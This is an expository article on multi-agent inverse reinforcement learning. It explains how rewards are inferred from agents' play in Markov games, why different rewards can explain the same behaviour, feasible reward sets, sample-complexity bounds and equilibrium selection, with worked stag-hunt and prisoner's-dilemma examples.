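# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning among agents that model one another

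## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what changes when agents respond to one another?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns high reward. Researchers use IRL to teach machines tasks that people can do but struggle to specify, such as driving, and to infer what people or animals value from what they do.

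Most IRL theory concerns one agent acting alone. In multi-agent IRL, several agents share an environment, and each has its own reward and chooses its actions partly based on what it expects the others to do. An observer who sees a driver brake at a junction can't tell from the braking alone whether the driver likes driving slowly or expects the other car not to stop.

### The single-agent problem

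The usual model of a lone decision-maker is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent finds itself in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and lands in a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to what it did there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

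$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher $G$. The long-run value of a single choice is $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

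Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) restate it in their review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, as determining which reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances. The observer may also have measurements of what the agent senses and a model of the environment.

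Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. For a finite set of states they characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Write $T_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, $T_a$ for the matrix under some other action $a$, and $R$ for the vector of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative $a$,

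$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. Multiplying it by the difference in transition probabilities gives what the agent would lose by deviating for one step, and an optimal agent never gains by deviating. However, $R = 0$ satisfies this condition whatever the agent did, and any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They chose among the solutions by favoring rewards that maximize the difference in value between the observed policy and its alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. This heuristic is not guaranteed to pick the agent's actual reward.

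### Agents that make mistakes

Under strict optimality a single slip by the demonstrator can rule out the true reward. Many IRL methods therefore assume logit choice, also known as Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are more probable but not certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how consistently the agent picks the higher-valued action. If two actions are worth 3 and 2, the agent picks the better one half the time at $\lambda = 0$, about 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, and more than 99% of the time at $\lambda = 5$. Ruiz-Serra and Harré read $\lambda$ as the degree of rationality that the observer attributes to the agent, which makes it an assumption as well as a fact about the agent. Only the product $\lambda Q$ enters the formula, so doubling the agent's rewards and halving $\lambda$ leaves its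 behavior unchanged.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart introduced, leads to much the same rule by a different derivation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state and action by a list of features $\phi$ (for a car, say, speed and distance to the kerb) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot \phi$. The observer looks for a policy with the same expected features as the demonstrator's. Such a policy has the same expected reward as the demonstrator's under the true weights, even if the observer never learns those weights. Many policies may meet this condition, so the observer chooses the most random one, on the principle of assuming nothing beyond the data.

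Solving that constrained problem introduces one multiplier per feature, and these multipliers are the reward weights. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights, with a bonus for randomness, and raising the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collected more of than that policy did. The final policy has the logit form, with a $Q$ that includes the bonus for future randomness.

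Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning should maximise causal entropy, which is the uncertainty in each action given the state the agent was in when it acted. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the environment's own unpredictability, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In a game, that unpredictability can come from another agent, so the same mistake would amount to modelling people as drawn to erratic partners.

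### Markov games and equilibria

A Markov game extends the decision process to $n$ agents. At every step all of them act at once, the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent $i$ has its own reward $R_i$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, a method for inferring rewards from recordings of interacting animals or simulated agents, spell out what this does to choice. Agent $i$ cannot see the others' current actions when it picks its own, so it has to average over a belief $\mu_i$ about them:

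$$\bar{Q}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \mu_i(a_{-i} \mid s)\; Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The belief also enters the $Q_i$ on the right, because the agent must forecast the others' later moves too. Substituting $\bar{Q}_i$ into the logit rule gives a logit response. The central difficulty of multi-agent IRL is that the observed choices depend on $\bar{Q}_i$, which mixes what the agent wants with what it believes.

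Game theory offers several ways to specify the belief. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the other agents do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. A logit equilibrium, or logit quantal response equilibrium, is the noisy counterpart. Each agent gives a logit response to the others' actual policies, so agents have correct beliefs but choose imperfectly. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, any limit of a sequence of logit equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. This result is due to McKelvey and Palfrey, and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) applies it state by state to Markov games. Level-k reasoning does not require correct beliefs; each agent responds as if the others reason one step less than it does. Zhang and colleagues point out that equilibrium and level-k models can share the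 same rewards and choice rule and differ only in the belief $\mu_i$.

How much an observer must infer depends on how far the agents' interests conflict. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single reward function describes both. In a nonzero-sum (general-sum) game, the agents' interests may partly coincide. The observer then needs a separate reward function for each agent, and the game may have several equilibria with quite different payoffs for the agents.

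### Two small games

Two nonzero-sum games, each with two players and two actions, serve as examples throughout. Each entry below is the payoff to the player choosing the row. The games are symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the other player's payoffs.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
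|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Logit players sometimes cooperate. If each cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff from defecting is $1 + p$ higher than from cooperating. The logit equilibrium at $\lambda = 1$ solves $p = 1/(1 + e^{1+p})$, so each player cooperates about 23% of the time. An observer who assumed error-free choice would have to explain this cooperation by attributing to the players a preference for cooperating that they don't have.

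In the stag hunt, the best action depends on what the other player does. If the other player hunts stag with probability $q$, stag is worth $4q$ and hare is worth 3, so stag is better only when $q$ exceeds three quarters. There are three Nash equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag three quarters of the time. With noisy players, the number of equilibria depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ there is one logit equilibrium, in which players choose stag about 6% of the time. At $\lambda = 4$ there are three, in which they choose stag almost never, about 87% of the time, or about 97% of the time.

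Somebody who hunts hare in this game may well prefer a shared stag. They may simply doubt that the other hunter will turn up.

### Theory of mind as inverse planning

People make this kind of inference about each other all the time. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to represent other people's beliefs, desires and intentions and to predict from these what they will do. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) reviews the idea that this ability amounts to IRL. On this account, people have a rough model of how others plan. They predict someone's actions by running the model forwards from a guess at that person's beliefs and desires, and explain actions by running it backwards to infer the beliefs and desires behind them, so the approach is also called inverse planning.

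The backwards step is usually Bayesian. For a candidate reward $R$ and candidate belief $b$,

$$P(R, b \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R, b)\; P(R, b)$$

In Jara-Ettinger's example, a friend fails to appear at a coffee shop. She might have lost track of time, got the date wrong, or gone to the shop's other branch. Since several explanations fit, it is sensible to consider them all and weight each by how well it accounts for her absence. In simple two-dimensional displays, this kind of inference produces judgements about goals, beliefs and desires that resemble those people make.

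*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) still equates theory of mind with IRL. Jara-Ettinger's paper, though, is more guarded than its title suggests. A reward function that assigns a number to each state does not easily express that someone enjoys coffee only after eating. Standard models also represent a belief as a probability for every possible state of the world, whereas people infer small fragments of what others think. Researchers disagree about which mental state the reward function represents, and have read it as goals, desires or intentions. Ruiz-Serra and Harré match rewards to desires, the agent's model of the environment to its beliefs, and its policy to its intentions.

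When two agents with theory of mind try to infer each other's values, they face an infinite regress. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida et al., 2008) describes the problem in terms of value functions. The value of a state to one player depends on how the other will behave there, which depends on the other's value function, which in turn depends on the first player's behaviour. Equilibrium models resolve the regress by assuming that beliefs are correct, and level-k models stop it at a finite depth.

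Ruiz-Serra and Harré write that going from two-player games to settings with more than two agents is "nontrivial and may result in emergent phenomena", particularly when sophisticated theory of mind is present. Emergent here means a pattern in the group that comes from the interaction and that nobody wrote into any one agent's reward. The claim is plausible, but they make it in one sentence near the end of a long review of mostly single-agent methods. They cite earlier work on multi-agent settings without giving an argument or experiment, or saying which phenomena they mean.

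*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) makes the opposite remark, just as briefly, calling the extension to several agents "simple". The paper trained a neural network to predict agents from their past behaviour, one agent at a time, without giving it a planning model to invert. The remark is about the formal set-up and is right about that, since writing down a Markov game takes only a few extra symbols, but inferring rewards in one is harder.

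### Other agents as part of the environment

The cheapest way to handle other agents is to pretend they are scenery. From agent $i$'s side, the next state then follows the probabilities

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is what the others actually do. If $\pi_{-i}$ never changes, this is an ordinary single-agent problem and single-agent IRL applies.

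Inverse reinforcement learning can even handle a partner who reacts, as long as the partner follows a fixed rule and the state records what the rule depends on. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the partner cooperates first and then always copies the agent's last move. If the state includes that last move, the partner is fully predictable. A purely selfish agent with $\gamma$ above two thirds does best by cooperating every time, because each defection gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, even if the agent returns to cooperation at once.

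The approach fails when the other agents' policies change and the model cannot represent the change. IRL usually assumes that the observed behaviour comes from a stationary policy, one that does not change over time (AIhub, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023). Suppose an agent and its partner play a hundred rounds of the stag hunt, and both hunt hare for the first fifty. The partner then switches to stag, and the agent, having anticipated the switch, also hunts stag for the remaining fifty.

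An observer who treats the partner as part of the environment pools all the rounds and finds that the partner and the agent each choose stag half the time. Under the logit rule, an even split means the two options are worth the same to the agent. If hare is worth 3, half the payoff of a successful stag hunt must also be 3, so the observer concludes that a stag is worth 6. The true value is 4. More rounds of the same pattern would make the observer more confident in the wrong value.

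Splitting the record at the switch would fix this toy case. In general, though, the agent and its partner change in response to each other, so there may be no clear point at which to split it. Inference is also harder when the partner never changes. If the partner always hunts hare, hunting stag yields no reward, and the observer learns almost nothing about how much the agent would value a stag it could actually catch. Zhang and colleagues give a related reason for using Markov games to study social behaviour: models that treat other individuals as part of the environment do not represent them as decision-makers with their own policies and rewards.

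### Where the observer stands

The difficulty of the inference depends on what the agents are doing while the observer watches and on whether the observer is also a player in the game.

**An outside observer of settled play** has the easiest inference problem, because the agents have stopped adjusting and what each expects of the others can reasonably be set equal to what the others do. In this setting, Zhang and colleagues assume that an unknown but stationary joint policy produced the recordings, and they calibrate each agent's belief to the behaviour of the rest. From recordings of animals foraging together, they inferred different rewards for leaders and followers. They claim only that these rewards are compatible with the behaviour, because without further assumptions, more than one set of rewards fits the data.

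An outside observer cannot make that substitution while the agents are still adapting. An early action may rest on a mistaken guess about a teammate, and the same agent may act differently ten steps later even though its reward has not changed. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) studies teams whose members do not know each other's goals at the start and adapt as they watch one another. In this setting, the observer has to infer each agent's beliefs at each point as well as its reward.

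An observer who also takes part in the interaction changes the behaviour under study. Sometimes this helps the observer, as when the robots Jara-Ettinger describes choose, among equally efficient routes, the one that reveals their destination soonest. When interests are opposed, it works against the observer. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* models agents who maximise reward, have theory of mind, and distort their signals for gain, much as a house buyer feigns disinterest to bring the price down. A seller who expects this holds to the asking price and can infer little from the buyer's apparent disinterest about how much the buyer wants the house.

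## Why can very different rewards explain the same play?

Many rewards fit even a lone agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's zero reward fits any behaviour, and so does any other constant reward, because an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that an algorithm may therefore return a constant if it requires only that the reward be consistent with the data.

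Shaping terms are a less obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent has no influence over where it started. If the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are exactly

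$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

for an arbitrary function $V$. Observed behaviour determines the first term, and the rest is a shaping term. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives descriptions of this kind for error-free choice, maximum-entropy choice and Boltzmann choice, and each contains a free $V$. A longer record of the same agent in the same environment therefore never removes it.

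Shaping does little harm while the environment stays the same. It shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the agent ranks its options as before. Games also allow reward changes that leave everyone's behaviour the same but reverse which outcome is best for the players.

### A prisoner's dilemma without the dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma and add 4 to each player's payoff whenever the other player defects.

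| Altered prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | 5 | 5 |

Defecting still gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium, and logit players at $\lambda = 1$ still cooperate about 23% of the time. The players' beliefs make no difference either, because whatever probability a player puts on the other defecting, the expected bonus is the same for both of that player's actions.

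But mutual defection now gives each player 5, the most either can get. Both players would refuse an enforceable promise to cooperate, which they would have welcomed in the original game. An observer who has only the record of play can't tell a social dilemma from a game without conflict, however long the record is.

In any single-round game, an observer can likewise add any function of the other players' actions to a player's payoff without changing that player's choices. In the stag hunt, adding 2 to each player's payoff whenever the other player hunts hare raises the payoff of mutual hare hunting to 5, above the 4 for hunting stag together. Both outcomes remain equilibria, but the players now prefer mutual hare hunting.

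### Why the trick changes in games with many stages

A player has no influence over the bonus in a single round, but it may have a great deal over many rounds, because its actions affect which states the other players act in.

Against the partner who copies the agent's last move, a selfish agent with the original payoffs and $\gamma$ above two thirds cooperates every time. If the agent also receives 4 whenever the partner defects, it does best by always defecting. Each defection makes the partner defect in the next round, so the agent earns 5 in every round, the highest payoff in the table. The bonus doesn't affect play in a single round, but here it changes the agent's behavior from constant cooperation to constant defection, so an observer could tell the two games apart.

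Let $W(s)$ be the discounted total of bonuses an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, given how everyone plays. The bonus is sure to leave the agent's policy unchanged only if the expected $W$ of the next state is the same whichever action the agent takes, but it often differs between actions.

The observer can restore the ambiguity by subtracting from the reward for each action the discounted value of the bonuses that action will later bring. With the copying partner, this means subtracting $4\gamma$ each time the agent defects. Defecting once and then cooperating again changes the agent's return by $2 - 4\gamma + \gamma = 2 - 3\gamma$, the same as with the original payoffs, so the agent still cooperates.

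This repair depends on the partner's strategy. Suppose a new partner defects whatever the agent does. An agent with the original payoffs gains 1 per round by defecting, so it defects too. An agent with the repaired payoffs would gain 1 but lose $4\gamma$ by defecting, so it cooperates. The two rewards fit the same record but predict opposite behaviour towards the new partner.

### The feasible reward set

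An observer who doesn't want to pick one reward arbitrarily can try to describe all of them. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be rational, given an assumed model of choice. In a Markov game with an observed Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$, it contains every list of rewards $(R_1, \dots, R_n)$ such that

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*; s) \;\geq\; V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*; s)$$

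for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$. Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted reward from $s$ onwards.

Agent $i$'s condition involves only its own reward and the others' observed policies, so the problem splits into one single-agent problem per agent. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues use this kind of reduction to extend IRL to many agents in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The split means that in a nonzero-sum game, an observer who learns one player's payoffs learns nothing about another's.

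Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried the feasible set over from single-agent theory and asked how much one equilibrium reveals. For an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and for joint actions in which the others keep to their equilibrium actions, they write the feasible rewards as

$$R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i(s') - A_i(s, a)$$

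where $a$ is the joint action and $A_i$ is what agent $i$ loses by deviating. This loss is zero for its equilibrium action and at least zero for any other. The free $V_i$ is the shaping term again, now one for each agent.

An agent's rewards for outcomes in which another agent deviates can take any value, because they do not enter the equilibrium condition. If two agents have ten actions each, agent $i$ has 100 rewards in every state, and only ten of them enter the condition. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt example, an observer who sees both players hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag.

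In one feasible game, each player gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they choose differently and −1 if both hunt hare. Stag is then the best choice whatever the other player does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In another feasible game, each player gets 2 if both hunt stag and −10 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. This game has two extra equilibria, absent from the original game, in which the players choose differently.

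A stricter definition requires a reward to support every equilibrium of the true game. This excludes the game that loses the hare equilibrium. But an observer rarely sees every equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general nonzero-sum Markov games. The stricter definition also fails to exclude the altered prisoner's dilemma, which has the same single equilibrium as the original.

### What the agents' mistakes reveal

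Freihaut and Ramponi's main remedy is entropy regularisation, the bonus for randomness used in maximum-entropy IRL. It leads to a logit equilibrium. They say they adopt it because it makes the equilibrium unique.

That uniqueness holds in zero-sum games, but not in nonzero-sum games generally. The stag hunt in the previous section has three logit equilibria at $\lambda = 4$. Even without uniqueness, every action now has positive probability, and how rarely an agent takes a bad action shows the observer how bad it is. The observed play therefore gives equations for the rewards instead of inequalities.

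With two players following policies $\mu$ and $\nu$, the equation for the first is

$$\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mu(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_b \nu(b \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s')$$

The left side is the reward for action $a$, averaged over the other player's actions. The observer can recover this average, up to the shaping term, but not the separate rewards that make it up.

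Even this helps in the stag hunt. Freihaut and Ramponi consider two players who have identical payoffs but different, known degrees of randomness. How often each player chooses stag gives one equation, and the two equations together determine how much better or worse stag is than hare against each of the partner's actions. This rules out both of the strange games. It doesn't determine the payoff levels, because adding the same amount to both entries in a column of the table doesn't change the play, which is how the altered prisoner's dilemma arose.

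Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the error in the recovered reward for a joint action $(a,b)$ caused by errors in the observer's estimates. The bound is the sum of the errors in the first player's policy, the transition probabilities and the second player's policy, divided by the product of the true and estimated probabilities of $b$. If the second player takes $b$ once in a hundred times, this multiplies the errors by about 10,000.

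### How much data the set takes

Some of the uncertainty arises because the observer estimates policies from a finite record. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) worked out how long this record must be for two-player, single-round games with payoffs between −1 and 1. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is small when every member of the true set of feasible payoffs has a close neighbour in the estimated set and vice versa.

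If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no finite sample is enough in general to estimate the set of feasible rewards accurately. Suppose a hunter's partner always hunts hare. If the hunter never hunts stag, his payoff for hunting stag alone may be equal to his payoff for hunting hare or any amount lower. If he hunts stag once in a million rounds, the two payoffs must be equal, because a player who randomises in exact equilibrium must be indifferent between his options. A record of a few thousand rounds will almost certainly look the same in both cases, even though the feasible sets are very different.

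Barbara and colleagues offer two ways out. The observer can assume that each action a player uses at all has probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. With $n$ actions per player, error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the number of observations then grows as

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The left-hand term reflects the wait to see rare actions. For an action with probability 1%, it takes about 300 rounds to be 95% sure of seeing it once. Alternatively, the observer can assume that the players are only approximately in equilibrium, so that neither could gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. The requirement then becomes $(n + \log(1/\delta))/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ for small $\epsilon$. This works because the tolerance makes the boundary that caused the problem less sharp, but it also enlarges the set of payoffs that count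 as explanations.

A very simple procedure reaches these rates. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns all payoffs that would make those frequencies an equilibrium. No procedure can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

For Markov games, Freihaut and Ramponi judge the estimated set by the Nash gap, which is the most any one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Each truly feasible reward must have a counterpart in the estimated set whose equilibrium has a Nash gap of at most $\epsilon$ in the true game, and the reverse must also hold. For two entropy-regularised players, their bound on the number of samples is of order

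$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \epsilon^2\, \Delta_{\min}^4}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|B|$ count the states and each player's actions, $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that either player gives any action. For an equilibrium without randomisation the bound has the same form, with the product of all agents' action counts and no $\Delta_{\min}$.

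Both bounds assume a simulator that can be queried for a next state from any state and joint action, including joint actions the agents would never take. Someone watching traffic or foraging animals has no such simulator. The factor $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$ can also be very large. For an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1, it is about 190 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 500 million at $\lambda = 5$. These are upper limits and the real requirement may be far lower, but it makes sense for it to increase with $\lambda$, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes reveals little about the actions it avoids.

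### Linear rewards and the rank condition

To shrink the set itself, the observer has to assume something more about the rewards. The usual assumption is that they are linear in $d$ known features, as in maximum-entropy IRL, so that $R(a,b) = \phi(a,b)\cdot\theta$. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* shows exactly when this is enough in a two-player zero-sum game with a known $\lambda$. Comparing each action with a baseline action, $a_1$ or $b_1$, gives

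$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,\big(\phi(a,b) - \phi(a_1,b)\big)\cdot\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(a_1)}$$

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\big(\phi(a,b) - \phi(a,b_1)\big)\cdot\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(b_1)}$$

With $m$ actions for one player and $n$ for the other, there are $m + n - 2$ equations, whose coefficients form a matrix with $d$ columns. The weights are unique if and only if this matrix has rank $d$, meaning that no combination of features drops out of every equation. If each player has ten actions, the game has 100 payoffs but gives only 18 equations, so the weights can be unique only if there are at most 18 features.

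To estimate the payoff matrix, the observer substitutes the observed action frequencies for $\mu$ and $\nu$ and solves the equations by least squares. With $N$ observations, the estimate's total squared error falls in proportion to $(m^2 + n^2)/N$. If the rank condition fails, the observer keeps every $\theta$ of bounded size that satisfies the equations to within a small tolerance. As $N$ grows and the tolerance shrinks, this set converges to the true feasible set, which still contains more than one point.

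The method extends to zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. At each step, the observer estimates the long-run values and subtracts the expected value of what follows to get the reward. The reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. The error guarantee also requires that transition probabilities be linear in the features and that the players reach every state often enough at every step.

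Rewards are easier to infer in zero-sum games because both players' choices provide evidence about the same payoffs. A bonus for one player whenever the other defects would be an equal penalty for the defector, who would then behave differently. In a nonzero-sum game, only a player's own choices provide evidence about its rewards, and a player with $m$ actions supplies $m - 1$ equations.

For the prisoner's dilemma that means one equation per player. Suppose the observer describes each outcome by the money the player earns (3, 0, 5 or 1) and by whether the other player defected. The feature for the other's defection has the same value whichever action the player takes, so it drops out of the equation, and the rank is 1 where the condition requires 2. If the observer leaves that feature out, this choice, rather than the data, rules out the altered game. The 23% cooperation rate then gives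 a weight of exactly 1 on money, and the observer recovers the social dilemma.

Picking a default solution can misrepresent the game, even when the rule for picking it looks neutral. When more than one set of reward weights fits the play, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* suggests choosing the smallest weights. Applied to a player in the prisoner's dilemma with all four payoffs free, this rule gives about 0.73 for mutual defection and about −0.21 for mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, mutual defection is the best outcome for both players, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

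Freihaut and Ramponi use a different restriction, which makes the reward a sum of one term for each player's action. They find that this determines the reward up to an additive constant in zero-sum games. But it excludes any interaction between the two actions, so it rules out the stag hunt.

### Watching the agent in more situations

The observer can collect more varied behaviour instead of restricting the rewards. Each new situation has its own feasible set of rewards, and the true reward has to lie in all of them.

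Kim and colleagues analyse which rewards can explain the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators in single-agent problems. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit all of them, and constant rewards always remain in it. The set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before and its shortfall from optimal is small enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 10% of its time on other pairs, a shortfall below 0.002 is sufficient, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The observer must know an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, and all demonstrators must share one reward. Players in a nonzero-sum game usually don't share a reward, so pooling their demonstrations in this way would be a mistake.

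Changing the environment can narrow the possible rewards further. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) cites earlier single-agent work in which Rolland and colleagues altered the dynamics until the reward became identifiable. In a game, this requires someone who can change the rules, rewards that stay the same when the rules change, and agents who reach equilibrium again before the observer starts recording their play.

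Bergerault and colleagues vary the opponent's policy in single-round games, where the opponent, called the leader, commits to a policy and the follower gives a logit response to it. They construct a game in which a leader who always plays the same policy cannot reliably learn enough about the follower's reward to choose well, even from infinitely many observations. Their algorithm therefore picks the leader policies that will draw the most informative responses. After $K$ such rounds, the leader's expected loss from imperfect knowledge falls roughly as $\sqrt{d/K}$, and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

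Their guarantee assumes that the features, $\lambda$ and the leader's own payoffs are known. In a nonzero-sum game, one player's payoffs don't constrain the other's, so knowing the leader's payoffs doesn't shrink the set of possible follower rewards, but the leader can use them to work out which differences between those rewards matter for its own decision. The guarantee also requires a follower who doesn't disguise its preferences once it notices the experiment, and a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the product of $\lambda$ and the bound on the size of the reward weights. An observer who is unsure what the agents believe about one another faces a further ambiguity.

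A leader could try every policy in the single-round prisoner's dilemma and still not find out whether the follower receives the bonus of 4, because the follower would make the same choices with or without it. To find out, the leader would have to play repeatedly and copy the follower's last move, so that the follower could earn the bonus by defecting.

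## How are rewards recovered in nonzero-sum games with many stages?

The feasible reward set contains the rewards that could explain the agents' play. An observer usually needs a single reward for each agent to predict what the agents will do next or to train a machine to imitate them. Every method for choosing these rewards depends on an assumption about how the agents settled on their play.

### Zero-sum games, where the choice of equilibrium matters little

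In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. If the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium. An observer can therefore compute each player's equilibrium payoff under a candidate reward without knowing which equilibrium they are playing.

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, start from both players' complete policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a Gaussian prior over rewards. Let $Q(s)$ be the matrix of long-run values to player 1, with a row for each of its own actions and a column for each of the opponent's, and let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$. The policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are in equilibrium exactly when, in every state and for every entry,

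$$Q(s)\,\pi_2(s) \leq V(s), \qquad Q(s)^{\top}\pi_1(s) \geq V(s)$$

The left condition means that no action earns player 1 more than $V(s)$, and the right one means that no action by player 2 reduces player 1's value below $V(s)$. With the policies fixed, $Q$ and $V$ are linear in the reward, so these conditions are linear too. The observer picks the reward with the highest prior probability among those that satisfy them. This takes one convex optimisation, without solving the game again for each candidate reward. Lin and colleagues also assume that each reward of interest has only one pair of equilibrium policies, so the observed policies have a likelihood of either one or zero.

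The zero reward satisfies all the conditions, so inference with a prior centred on zero would return zero. In these experiments, the recovered rewards depended heavily on what the observer knew beforehand. In a simulated soccer game, an agent that used rewards learned under the weakest priors had no chance of winning, while the strongest priors gave rewards essentially as good as the true ones. The prior's covariance, which describes which rewards the observer expects to rise and fall together, mattered more than its mean.

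### The equilibrium selection problem

Equilibria of a nonzero-sum game can have different values. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, and 3 in either of the other two equilibria. Suppose the game has an earlier stage in which one hunter can take a day's paid work instead of hunting, and he always takes the work. An observer who believes the hunters would have hunted stag will infer that the work is worth at least 4 to him, while one who believes they would have hunted hares will infer only that it is worth at least 3. The observer can't tell from the record which belief is right, because it contains no hunting.

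Predicting play from a candidate reward is difficult because the resulting game may have several equilibria. If it has three, for example, it is unclear what likelihood the reward gives to the one that the observer saw. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give this as the reason why the zero-sum method doesn't carry over. An observer who sees complete policies in every state can avoid the problem by asking only whether a given reward makes those policies an equilibrium.

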